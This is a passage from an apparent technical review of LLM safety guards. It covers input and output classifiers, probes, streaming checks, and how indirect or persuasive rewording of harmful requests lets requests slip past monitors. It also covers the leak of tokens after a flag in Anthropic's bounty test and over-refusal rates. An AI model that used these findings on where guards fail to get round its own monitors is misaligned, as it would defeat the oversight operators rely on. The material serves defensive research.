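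Karne then changed the activations directly, a method called steering. From half the requests, he calculated the average shift in Qwen3Guard's activations between the indirect and blunt versions. He added this shift to the activations for indirect requests in the other half, choosing only requests that the target model answered. The text stayed the same. In each of eight layers, the calculation was

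new activation = old activation + α × s × e

where e is the direction of the average shift, s is its size, and α sets the strength of the push. An α of 1 moves the request by one full average step from indirect to blunt.

The table shows the share of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged after each push. For comparison, Karne tried the shift with its harm component removed, a shift calculated from harmless requests in the same three wordings, and a random direction.

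| Strength (α) | Explicitness shift | Harm component removed | Shift from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The column for harmless requests is the most informative. Because these requests were harmless, the shift should mostly represent a change in wording, yet a full step made the guard flag nearly every request. The random push had almost no effect, so simple disruption of the network can't explain the result.

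Karne tested only one guard, and removing one harm direction may leave other information about harm in the activations. He applied the push only to harmful requests, so the results don't show whether it would make the guard flag harmless ones just as readily. He describes the experiment as consistent with his explanation, not as proof of it.

### Would the model's activations or a second guard help?

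Text guards don't have access to the target model's activations, so a monitor that uses them might have better information. Karne tested two activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on the target model's activations. One used the last token of the request (a token is a word or part of a word), and the other could give weight to any token. He also tested Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. All three can classify a request before the model starts to reply.

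The probes and Latent Guard did no better. Of the indirect requests, the probes caught 67% and 71% of those the model refused, but only 21% and 22% of those it answered. Latent Guard caught 66% of the refused requests and 24% of the answered ones. Most of the answered requests had harm readings below Latent Guard's threshold, so a monitor built on that reading tends to miss the same requests that the model fails to refuse.

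*Before the Last Token* also found that probes reading only the final token had high recall on plainly harmful prompts but missed many jailbreaks. Its analysis shows that evidence of harm often appears earlier in the prompt. But reading more of the prompt is probably not enough by itself, since Karne's second probe had access to every token and caught only 22% of the answered requests.

Operators often combine several guards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Karne tried all 21 pairs of his seven monitors, blocking a request if either one flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests with each guard at its own 1% threshold, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also raised more false alarms, flagging 1.8% of harmless prompts. With its threshold set to flag the same 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116.

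When Karne held each pair to a total false positive rate of 1%, no pair beat the best single guard under this rule. The pair of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 163 requests. Averaging their scores reduced the misses to 133, but this was the only pair for which averaging beat the best single guard. All seven monitors together missed 184.

Karne attributes the poor results to the shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss requests together more often than chance would predict. The limit on false alarms seems to matter at least as much, because each guard in a pair needs a stricter threshold to stay within the limit, and that cancels most of the benefit of adding a second guard. Even if the errors of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard had been unrelated, the pair would have missed about 149 requests at the 1% limit, only four fewer than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

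### Retraining the guard

Training can weaken the shortcut. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and kept the other 197 for testing. The target model answered 105 of the test requests in indirect form. He tried several mixtures of training data and reset the threshold each time to flag 1% of the 10,000 harmless prompts.

The table shows what improved and what got worse with each mixture. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The last column is average recall on 24 harmful test sets that the guard had not seen in training.

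| Training data | Recall on the 105 answered requests | False positives on harmless text in indirect wording | False positives on XSTest | Recall on other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, plus ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings, plus ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
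| Harmful and harmless requests, both in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with violent words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The third row shows how easily a guard can learn a new shortcut. This guard's training data used indirect wording only in harmful examples, and the guard then flagged 16% of harmless requests phrased that way. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data nearly eliminated these false flags and left recall at 89%.

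False alarms on dangerous-sounding questions were harder to remove. They rose from about 1 in 250 to between 12 and 34 in 250, depending on the mixture. Even the version in the last row, designed to reduce them, flagged 12 times as many XSTest questions as the original guard. It also had lower recall than the guard in the fourth row on requests wrapped in persuasive arguments (23% against 36%).

To reduce false positives, Karne added 1,350 harmless questions about sensitive subjects, from a collection called OR-Bench, to the training mixture in the fourth row. False positives on XSTest fell by only about one percentage point, while recall on persuasive requests dropped from 36% to 4%. His explanation is that OR-Bench questions are themselves indirect, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording on a sensitive subject as a sign of safety.

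The method also worked on Llama Guard 3, but with a larger increase in false positives. Training on both kinds of request in all three wordings raised its recall on the answered requests from 5% to 90%, and its false positive rate on XSTest from 1.6% to 30%. With the penalty, the false positive rate was 13%.

The retrained guards' high recall suggests that an indirect message usually contains useful clues for a guard, though an innocent person might sometimes send the same words. A guard sees only the indirect message, while the models and people who checked Karne's rewrites could compare the different versions and so knew what the indirect one was supposed to mean. However, the harmless requests in the indirect-wording test came from ordinary chats. Innocent questions about the same dangerous subjects would be a harder test, and the XSTest results suggest that they would cause more false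 alarms.

### Do the findings hold for other models?

Karne repeated the main test with Qwen3-32B as the target model. Qwen answered 482 of the indirect requests, 114 of the direct ones and 27 of the blunt ones. The guards received the same text as before, so their scores didn't change, but they now had more answered requests to catch. Llama Guard 3's recall was 3.4 times as high on the indirect requests Qwen refused as on those it answered, while gpt-oss-safeguard's recall was about the same on both. The best guard missed 195 of the 470 requests that Qwen refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one.

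The pattern should be weaker for a target model that rarely refuses anything, because a guard that recognises blunt wording then prevents a lot of harm. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a small model that answered 527 of 720 requests labelled harmful, most of them bluntly worded. Their input check reduced that number to 17.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) independently tested part of Karne's explanation in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They studied 15 open-weight models with 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, all reworded. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the target model refused, typically about 4.5%. At these thresholds, Llama Guard 3 caught 40% of the harmful requests, while the typical model refused 32%. The guard caught refused requests 4.2 times as often as answered ones.

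That ratio isn't directly comparable with Karne's, because Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They had a language model audit 135 replies that this method had classed as answers to harmful requests, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or toned-down answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Many of the "answered" requests that Llama Guard 3 missed may therefore have caused no harm.

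Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar's main contribution concerns monitors that read activations. They compared cases in which two models disagreed about whether to refuse the same request, and checked whether each monitor's score followed its own model's decision. A result of 0 means the scores don't depend on that decision, and a direct measure of the model's tendency to refuse scored about 0.45. Latent Guard scored 0.04 when it read the end of the user's request, which fits Karne's account of a shared response to wording. It scored 0.23 when it read the last position before the reply. They conclude that the monitor partly reads the model's plan to refuse at that point, so it tends to miss requests that the model is about to answer.

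The study also suggests that some input checks can do much better. Jev, the guard that Cognetti and Krishnamachari used, caught 52% of the answered requests, while Llama Guard 3 caught only 19% under the same rule. Jev still did better on the refused requests, catching 92% of them.

Wording still affected both guards. Of the requests that Llama Guard 3 flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% with a persuasive justification added. Jev flagged 54%. These figures use each guard's normal threshold.

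The two studies have conflicting results on whether a lower threshold would fix Llama Guard 3. In the later study, rewording reduced the guard's AUROC by at most 0.03, so it still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones about as well as before. In Karne's test, its AUROC fell from 0.99 on blunt requests to 0.70 on indirect ones, and a much lower threshold still left most of the 344 requests undetected. The type of rewording probably explains much of the difference, because a persuasive argument can leave the harmful request explicit, while Karne's indirect versions only imply it.

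Karne's guards saw only requests, so his study doesn't show how well output checks would do on the same cases. A reply may state plainly what the request only implied, which should make the harm easier to detect. But his graders judged each answer against the original request, while an output check in a real system would have only the softened request for context. Guards that judge replies also have their own shortcut, which is to rely on the refusal phrases that Feng and colleagues studied.

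## What can a guard learn from the reply, and how early?

The reply contains the text that would do the harm. A user can disguise a request as a story or translate it into another language, but the reply is useful to them only if it supplies what they wanted. An output check can therefore look for the same content however the user asked. The policy in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reflects this difference between requests and replies by limiting the "Jailbreak" category to user messages and classifying replies by the kind of harm they contain.

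A guard can't judge some replies without seeing the prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* gives the example of "Sure, here is the recipe", which is harmful or harmless depending on what the user asked for.

Harmless text can also look dangerous. The same paper describes false alarms on "shoot" in a reply about photography and on "kill the lights". Sport also causes false alarms, as with the judo answer that Jev scored at 0.80. But flagging a battle scene in a novel is correct under Qwen3Guard's policy, because its violence category includes depictions of violence.

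The other drawback is that an output check can't start until the target model begins writing. By the time it runs, the operator has already paid for the model to process the prompt and write at least part of the reply.

### An early test with ordinary chat models

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple output check. It gave a finished reply, without the prompt, to a second copy of a chat model and asked whether the text was harmful. The judges were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, tested on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies from each model.

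Llama 2, acting as the judge, raised far fewer false alarms when the reply came before the question about harm. With the question first, it flagged 42% of its own harmless replies, including one about opening a spreadsheet, and 80% of GPT-3.5's. With the reply first, those rates fell to 9% and 38%. It caught at least 96% of harmful replies in every case. Phute and colleagues suggest that asking about harm first made the model overcautious.

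GPT-3.5 made no false alarms with either order, so the effect may be limited to weaker judges. The test was small, and the researchers hand-picked explicitly harmful Llama 2 replies, which probably made them easy to spot.

### How a streaming classifier scores a reply

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming check that Anthropic built. The check works alongside a separate input classifier to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

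Both classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned on synthetic examples. The "constitution" in the title is a written list of forbidden and permitted topics. Another model wrote requests and replies for each topic, and the researchers then varied them by paraphrasing, translating and adding known jailbreak techniques.

The output classifier has an extra layer, called a value head, that produces a score between 0 and 1 at every token. It works in a loop:

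1. The target model writes a token.
2. The classifier reads that token, reusing its stored calculations for the earlier ones.
3. The value head estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the system stops the reply. Otherwise, the target model continues.

The score is a forecast about the whole reply, not a judgement of the latest word. This follows from the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

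loss = λ × L + the sum, over every position t, of BCE(y, p(t))

y is 1 if the full reply is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p(t) is the classifier's prediction after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −ln p(t) for a harmful reply and −ln(1 − p(t)) for a harmless one, so it is largest for confident mistakes. L, weighted by λ, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss and helps prevent overfitting. Every position gets the label of the full reply, so the classifier learns to raise its score when an opening tends to lead to a harmful reply.

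The researchers also had to account for the fact that a stopped reply stays stopped. A high score early on ends the reply even if later scores would have been low. They therefore trained the classifier partly on its running maximum, the highest score so far:

p(t) = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. Using the running maximum from the beginning can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then gives the model anything to learn from.

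### An example with invented scores

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the target model complies with the request to write the humiliating message to a classmate. For simplicity, the classifier scores whole words.

| | Here | is | one: | Everyone | knows | you | smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Highest so far | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

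The system stops the reply at "smell". If it holds each word back until the classifier has scored it, the user sees only the first six words.

Now suppose another user asks how to kill a Python process.

| | Kill | the | process | with | this | command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Highest so far | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

This reply passes at a threshold of 0.80. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would stop the insult one word earlier, but it would also stop the Python answer at its first word.

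In training, the running maximum also penalizes the classifier more for brief spikes on harmless text, as the second reply shows. With the current scores, the BCE terms for this harmless reply add up to 1.71, mostly from "Kill". With the running maximum, the same early mistake counts at all six positions, and the total rises to 7.22.

### How the input classifier differs

Anthropic's input classifier reads the user's whole input inside a template that describes the task, and classifies it by predicting the word that follows a phrase such as "The dialog was".

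| | Input classifier | Output classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | The whole input | The reply only |
| When it judges | Once | At every token |
| How it gives a verdict | Predicts the next word | Value head gives a score |
| Average text per exchange | 19,323 tokens | 607 tokens |

The researchers also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code or otherwise make the reply unreadable without the prompt. This covers a weakness of the output classifier, which doesn't see the prompt. (Anthropic's 2026 successor system does score replies in the context of their prompts.)

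The team used a value head for the classifier that checks replies because it made streaming simpler, though in their tests it was somewhat less accurate than predicting the next word. Next-word prediction also worked better for the input classifier, where the gap was larger.

### What Anthropic's tests found

The best-known result comes from an early prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to all ten test questions. About 183 people took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours attacking it (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave.

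But the prototype would have been unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons only, with many more examples of harmless content. They tested this version automatically:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out jailbreak attempts refused, without classifiers | 14% |
| Held-out jailbreak attempts refused, with classifiers | Over 95% |
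| Rise in refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% |

The held-out attempts used techniques that the researchers had left out of the training data. However, they chose the classifiers' thresholds to maximise detection on their collection of jailbreaks, so the 95% may be somewhat optimistic.

The rise in refusals was about 19 of the 5,000 conversations. It was larger for people asking about chemistry. The target model refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry conversations on its own, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false positive rate was 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions from the GPQA benchmark.

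Nearly all the extra computation comes from the input classifier. The two classifiers are the same size, and the estimate assumes that one processes the input once and the other processes the reply once. With the average lengths in the table above, the output classifier processes only 3% of the text, so it accounts for less than one of the 23.7 percentage points. Its share would be larger if it also had to process the prompt.

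These results are for both classifiers together. In a separate test on a sample of prompts from the human attackers, 14% of attacks succeeded against the safety-trained model alone. Adding the input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The test does not show how well an output check would work alone.

The team also tested each classifier on unfamiliar attack techniques. Output classifiers did better on these than on familiar ones, and Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the techniques were new to the input classifier, but the replies they produced may still have resembled those in the output classifier's training data. This fits the idea that disguising a request does little to disguise the answer. Second, the unfamiliar attacks tended to make the target model write worse replies, which may have looked more suspicious. If that is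 the main reason, the advantage could shrink against attacks that don't make the model's writing worse.

### How much gets out before the stop?

A streaming check can flag a harmful reply and still fail if the flag comes too late. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. For each attempt that the output classifier blocked, they cut the reply where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold and asked a language model whether the text before the cut was already harmful. The model rated it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

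That denominator includes attempts that the input classifier stopped before the output classifier was needed. Late stops would be a larger share of the replies that the output classifier stopped.

The software around the classifier can fail too. During the bounty programme, one report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the classifier had flagged the harmful replies, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag. That is roughly 100 words of English, which can be enough for the important part of an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

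### Does the guard read the reply or guess from the prompt?

A guard that sees both the prompt and the reply can appear to detect harm early by judging only the prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports this problem in the first version of its streaming guard. Of the 144,721 unsafe replies in that guard's training data, 98% were harmful from the first token. The guard could therefore learn to flag a reply immediately if the prompt looked bad.

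The researchers tested for this with 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one stayed safe and the other turned harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged only the safe one. On the harmful replies, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began, which would look excellent if detection time were the only measure.

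To correct this, the team trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new replies, with a safe and a harmful version for each prompt. About half of the harmful ones began safely. The team then averaged the weights of the old and new guards. On six public test sets, false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912, and the average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6. The team had used the guard's errors on those test sets to plan the new training data, so the gain may be smaller on other text.

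Averaging also lost some of the improvement in early detection. In an earlier round of the work, the averaged guard caught 47.6% of replies that turned harmful partway, while the new guard alone caught 72.6%. But the new guard's F1 on the public test sets was almost five points lower, so an operator who chose by F1 would pick the averaged guard, which misses more of these replies.

Other developers also have to decide which tokens to label as harmful. *Kelp* (2025), which describes another streaming guard, warns that training on only the last token teaches a guard to react late. The Qwen team tried to find the first unsafe token in each reply by cutting the reply at successive points and having several models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, a judge model checked whether the text up to that point was already harmful. The judge was needed because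 models can continue harmless text in harmful ways.

### How quickly do other guards react?

The Qwen team then tested their streaming guard on 813 replies in which people had marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence in about 86% of cases. On 569 examples that included a model's reasoning before its final answer, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only 66.8% of them. Reasoning is harder to judge because it is informal and because a model may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it.

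*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a faster guard, which read 18% of the tokens on average and reached an average F1 above 0.95 across harmful and harmless replies. The guard relied on more than the prompt, because one that flagged every reply to a harmful prompt and passed all the others would score about 0.78 on data with the same mix.

Differences in writing style may have helped the guard tell harmful replies from harmless ones, though. About 40% of the harmful replies that Li and colleagues collected came from a single model without safety training, while all the harmless ones came from an existing dataset. The HaloGuard team had a similar problem when different models wrote the safe and harmful versions of their training replies. Accuracy on their paired test rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on the public test sets rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute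 part of the gap between these two gains to the guard learning each model's style.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight guards by checking each reply after every sentence. The table shows results for seven of them on WildGuardTest, the test set published with WildGuard. The false positive column gives the share of safe replies that the guard flagged at any point.

| Guard | Unsafe replies caught within 1 sentence | Within 2 | Within 6 | False positives |
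|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 60% | 63% | 70% | 14.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 37% | 42% | 60% | 7.7% |
| WildGuard | 65% | 71% | 79% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, full-reply version | 64% | 71% | 80% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 34% | 53% | 67% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, with instructions only | 23% | 39% | 73% | 16.3% |
| SentGuard | 83% | 89% | 94% | 4.5% |

The researchers trained their own guard, SentGuard, on replies cut off after different numbers of sentences. It caught 89% of harmful replies within two sentences, compared with 61% when they trained it only on full replies. Across all five test sets, it caught 90.5% within two sentences, with a false positive rate of 7.41%.

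These figures count sentences from the start of the reply, not from the start of the harmful text. A guard that flags a reply at its first sentence may have detected harm in that sentence, or it may have correctly predicted that harm would follow. The user is protected either way, but a guard that predicts well on these test sets may do worse when a harmless question gets a harmful answer. SentGuard's low false positive rate is some evidence that it judges the reply and not only the prompt, because many of the safe replies in WildGuardTest answer harmful prompts.

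### What does judging early cost in accuracy?

A streaming guard has many chances to raise a false alarm during a reply. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several such guards, counts a reply as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point, and a real system would stop the reply there too. If a guard had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm at each token, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly stop about 6% (1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁷) of harmless replies of 607 tokens, the average length in Anthropic's sample. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the percentage would probably be lower, but it would still rise with the length of the reply.

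Developers reduce the risk of stopping a harmless reply by requiring more evidence before the guard acts. Qwen3Guard requires two flagged tokens in a row. Li and colleagues let the operator choose how many harmful tokens the guard must find. HaloGuard 2.0 stops the reply after either one token that scores at least 0.975 or two in a row that score at least 0.70. Its developers kept the single-token rule to catch very short harmful replies.

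Guards built for finished text can do badly on fragments. Yu and colleagues tested guards on replies that include the model's reasoning. The full-reply version of Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of safe replies at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. Qwen3Guard's streaming version flagged 13%.

The gap is much smaller when each version of Qwen3Guard is used for its intended task. Across seven English test sets, the streaming versions' average F1 was 1.9 to 2.8 points lower than the full-reply versions', depending on model size. For the largest model, one of the bigger drops was on replies to XSTest questions, where F1 fell from 92.1 to 87.5 with the stricter setting.

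An average F1 doesn't show whether the streaming guard misses more or raises more false alarms. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured both for the smallest Qwen3Guard models, with GPT-4o as the target model. In this test, the streaming version was stricter than the full-reply version. Its false refusal rate on harmless but sensitive questions was higher (28.4% compared with 17.1%), but fewer jailbreaks succeeded (17.2% compared with 30.3%).

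Wang and colleagues attribute many false refusals to missing context. A streaming guard may stop a reply at the word "overdose" before the text makes clear that it is about preventing one. So when their streaming guard flags a token, another version of the same model predicts how the reply will continue, reasons about that continuation and gives its own verdict. The system stops the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

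This reduced false refusals from 28.7% to 7.2%, while successful jailbreaks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. But the target model keeps writing while the second model reasons for up to 1,024 tokens, so users could see more of a harmful reply before it stops unless the system holds back the new text.

### Holding text back

An operator can prevent most leaks by showing text only after the guard has checked it. Yu and colleagues do this one sentence at a time. While the guard checks one sentence, the target model writes the next one into a hidden buffer.

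They estimated the delay by replaying replies that averaged 160 tokens, in 16 chunks of about ten tokens. The guard took 36 milliseconds per chunk. If the target model paused for every check, the checks would add 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, the guard usually finishes before the next chunk is ready, so the added delay is 36 milliseconds in total when the model writes at up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the delay rises to about 103 milliseconds. The user also waits for the first chunk before seeing anything.

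Buffering a reply doesn't let the guard withdraw a sentence that it judged harmless and released. If the harm comes from several sentences combined, the user will already have the earlier ones by the time the guard can detect it.

Stopping a reply early also saves some of the cost of generating it. SentGuard reached its decision after 5% to 27% of an unsafe reply's tokens, depending on the test set, which saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per reply. But the prompt can cost more than the reply. In Anthropic's sample, the average input was about 32 times as long as the average reply. Even if each output token costs five times as much as an input token, processing the input accounts for about 86% of the target model's cost, and an output check can't save any of that, however early it stops the reply.

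## Does the same guard do better on prompts or on replies?

Most guards score higher on prompts than on replies when researchers compare the guards' verdicts with labels for the text being judged. Much of the difference comes from the choice of test sets. Other studies count how many harmful replies a guard would stop as an input check and as an output check. In the best-known of these studies, the two checks stopped similar numbers, and the output check raised fewer false alarms.

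### Scores on labelled prompts and replies

Inan and colleagues tested the first Llama Guard on prompts and replies in 2023 and found almost no difference in performance. Its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall, was 0.945 on prompts and 0.953 on replies. Random scoring would give an AUPRC of about 0.48 on prompts and 0.53 on replies, the shares of harmful items in the full dataset. OpenAI's moderation service, which doesn't distinguish users from assistants, scored 0.764 on prompts and 0.769 on replies.

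The gaps were wider within some categories. For self-harm, Llama Guard scored 0.842 on prompts and 0.943 on replies. For illegal weapons, it scored higher on prompts (0.798) than on replies (0.716). But a quarter of the dataset would contain only about 22 self-harm prompts and 24 self-harm replies, so a few items could account for the self-harm gap.

These scores also make the guard look better than it is, because Meta's red team labelled the test items under the same policy that the guard learned. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations labelled under a different policy, Llama Guard's AUPRC on prompts was 0.626.

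Later papers mostly report F1:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

*HaloGuard 2.0* compiles published F1 scores for guards that judge both prompts and replies. The table shows average scores over English test sets, multiplied by 100. The middle column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out two test sets that contain only harmful prompts.

| Guard | Year | Prompts, 7 test sets | Prompts, without the 2 all-harmful sets | Replies, 6 test sets |
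|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 2024 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 70.5 |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 85.8 | 80.4 | 81.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 75.9 | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 2025 | 86.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 2025 | 88.1 | – | 80.9 |
| Shieldstral | 2026 | 88.9 | – | 82.5 |
| HaloGuard, 0.8B | 2026 | 90.9 | 87.5 | 83.6 |

HaloGuard uses separate models for prompts (version 1.0) and replies (version 2.0), which share a written policy. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a single guard with 3 billion parameters that reads text and images. Its overall F1 on text was 84.9, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard's, which is almost seven times as large.

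Across all seven prompt sets, every guard in the table does better on prompts than on replies, by 2.6 to 8.9 points. Without the two sets that contain only harmful prompts, only HaloGuard still does clearly better on prompts. Llama Guard 3 does one point better on prompts, and Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard do slightly better on replies.

### Why the two columns aren't directly comparable

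The HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests prompt sets contain only harmful prompts. A guard can't raise a false alarm on them, so a program that flagged every prompt would get a perfect score. By contrast, half of HarmBench's 400 replies are safe. WildGuard scored 98.9 on the HarmBench prompts and 86.3 on the replies, but false alarms could lower only the second score.

The choice of test sets can matter more than whether the guard is checking prompts or replies. On prompts, Llama Guard 4 averages 82.5 over the five sets used in *GLiGuard*, which include both all-harmful sets. It averages 75.9 over all seven prompt sets in the table. Without the two all-harmful sets, its average falls to 67.2, about 15 points below the *GLiGuard* figure.

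F1 also depends on the share of harmful items. In WildGuardTest, 16.7% of the replies are harmful. HaloGuard 2.0 caught 69.9% of these and wrongly flagged 4.9% of the safe ones, for an F1 of 71.9. If half of the replies had been harmful, the same two rates would have given an F1 of about 80.

This makes some scores hard to interpret. SafeRLHF is a collection of questions and answers with human safety labels. In its test set, 55.2% of the replies are unsafe, so a program that flagged every reply would get an F1 score of 71.1. Llama Guard 3 scored 45.2, WildGuard 64.2 and Qwen3Guard 70.5. All three would be far more useful than that program, but F1 doesn't count the harmless text a guard correctly lets through. On WildGuardTest, flagging every reply would score only 28.6.

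Test sets also differ in what they count as unsafe, especially for prompts. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which counts "controversial" text as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. The 8-billion-parameter version did better in strict mode on the Aegis prompts, with an F1 of 91.4 against 76.0, but better in loose mode on ToxicChat, with 82.8 against 68.9. Changing the mode moved F1 by an average of 7.5 points across the seven prompt sets and 1.8 points across seven reply sets.

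*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that the makers of these test sets disagree about risk. Some allow a borderline prompt because they expect the target model to answer it safely, while others would stop it before the model sees it. They have less room to disagree about a finished reply.

Choosing a guard's strictness separately for each test set can also raise scores more on prompts than on replies. The Qwen team's headline averages use whichever mode scores better on each test set, which gives 90.0 for prompts and 83.9 for replies. With strict mode on every test set, the averages are 86.2 and 83.6. *HaloGuard 2.0* uses one rule for all its test sets, because messages in real use don't come labelled with the test set they resemble, but its developers chose that rule using the same test sets. When they chose it on half of each set and tested it on the other half, the average for replies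 was 83.3 instead of 83.6.

### Test sets that label both

Some test sets have labels for both prompts and replies, which allows a closer comparison. The next table gives F1 on two of them. NVIDIA made both Aegis 2.0 and NemoGuard, an earlier version of its safety guard.

| Guard | Aegis 2.0, prompts | Aegis 2.0, replies | WildGuardTest, prompts | WildGuardTest, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.4 | 66.1 | 76.4 | 69.5 |
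| Llama Guard 4 | 70.6 | 63.7 | 73.0 | 66.4 |
| WildGuard | 80.7 | 83.2 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| NemoGuard | 86.8 | 87.6 | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 86.1 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 78.9 |
| HaloGuard, 0.8B | 87.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 71.9 |

Neither prompts nor replies are consistently easier to check on Aegis 2.0, where 48.5% of the replies are unsafe. WildGuard and NemoGuard did better on replies, Qwen3Guard did equally well on both, and the other three did better on prompts.

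On WildGuardTest, all six guards did better on prompts. Target models refused many of the harmful prompts in this set, so harmful cases are rarer among the replies, which lowers F1. This difference probably explains about a third of HaloGuard's 24-point gap between prompts and replies, since its F1 on replies would rise by about eight points if half the replies were harmful.

The rest of the gap seems to arise because harmful replies are harder to detect than harmful prompts. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 30.1% of the harmful replies in WildGuardTest. Its developers say the adversarial prompts in this set are easy to flag but the harmful replies are hard to find. An attack can be obvious from its wording even when the harm in the reply is subtle.

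Guards also did better on prompts than on replies in PolyGuardPrompts, a set of 1,709 conversations in 17 languages, many translated from WildGuard's data. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 83.0 on prompts and 80.0 on replies, Shieldstral scored 84.6 and 78.3, and the multilingual HaloGuard models scored 86.1 and 83.1. Only 16.6% of the replies are unsafe, so this comparison has the same problem as the one on WildGuardTest.

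### How reliable are the labels?

All these scores treat the labels as correct. While cleaning the training data for Llama Guard 3, Meta's researchers found that labelling user prompts was "a much harder task for both humans and LLMs". Human labels were slightly better than model labels, especially for borderline prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives no agreement figures to show that prompts are harder to label. A plausible reason is that someone labelling a prompt has to guess what the user wants and what a model might say, whereas someone labelling a reply can read the answer. Berlin and Swanda's annotators, for example, often disagreed about intent.

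People disagree about replies too. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues had two annotators label 1,050 prompt-reply pairs by whether the reply complied with a malicious intent. The annotators agreed on 92.6% of the pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. The percentage is high partly because most of the replies were plainly harmless. One annotator marked 161 replies as harmful and the other marked 103. These totals and the agreement rate imply that 93 replies were marked as harmful by both.

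The first annotator's labels would get an F1 of about 70 if they were scored like a guard's, with the second annotator's labels taken as correct. So a careful human reader could get a mediocre score on data like this just by using a different threshold for what to flag. The judge model that labelled the full dataset agreed more closely with the first annotator, with an F1 of about 85 by the same calculation.

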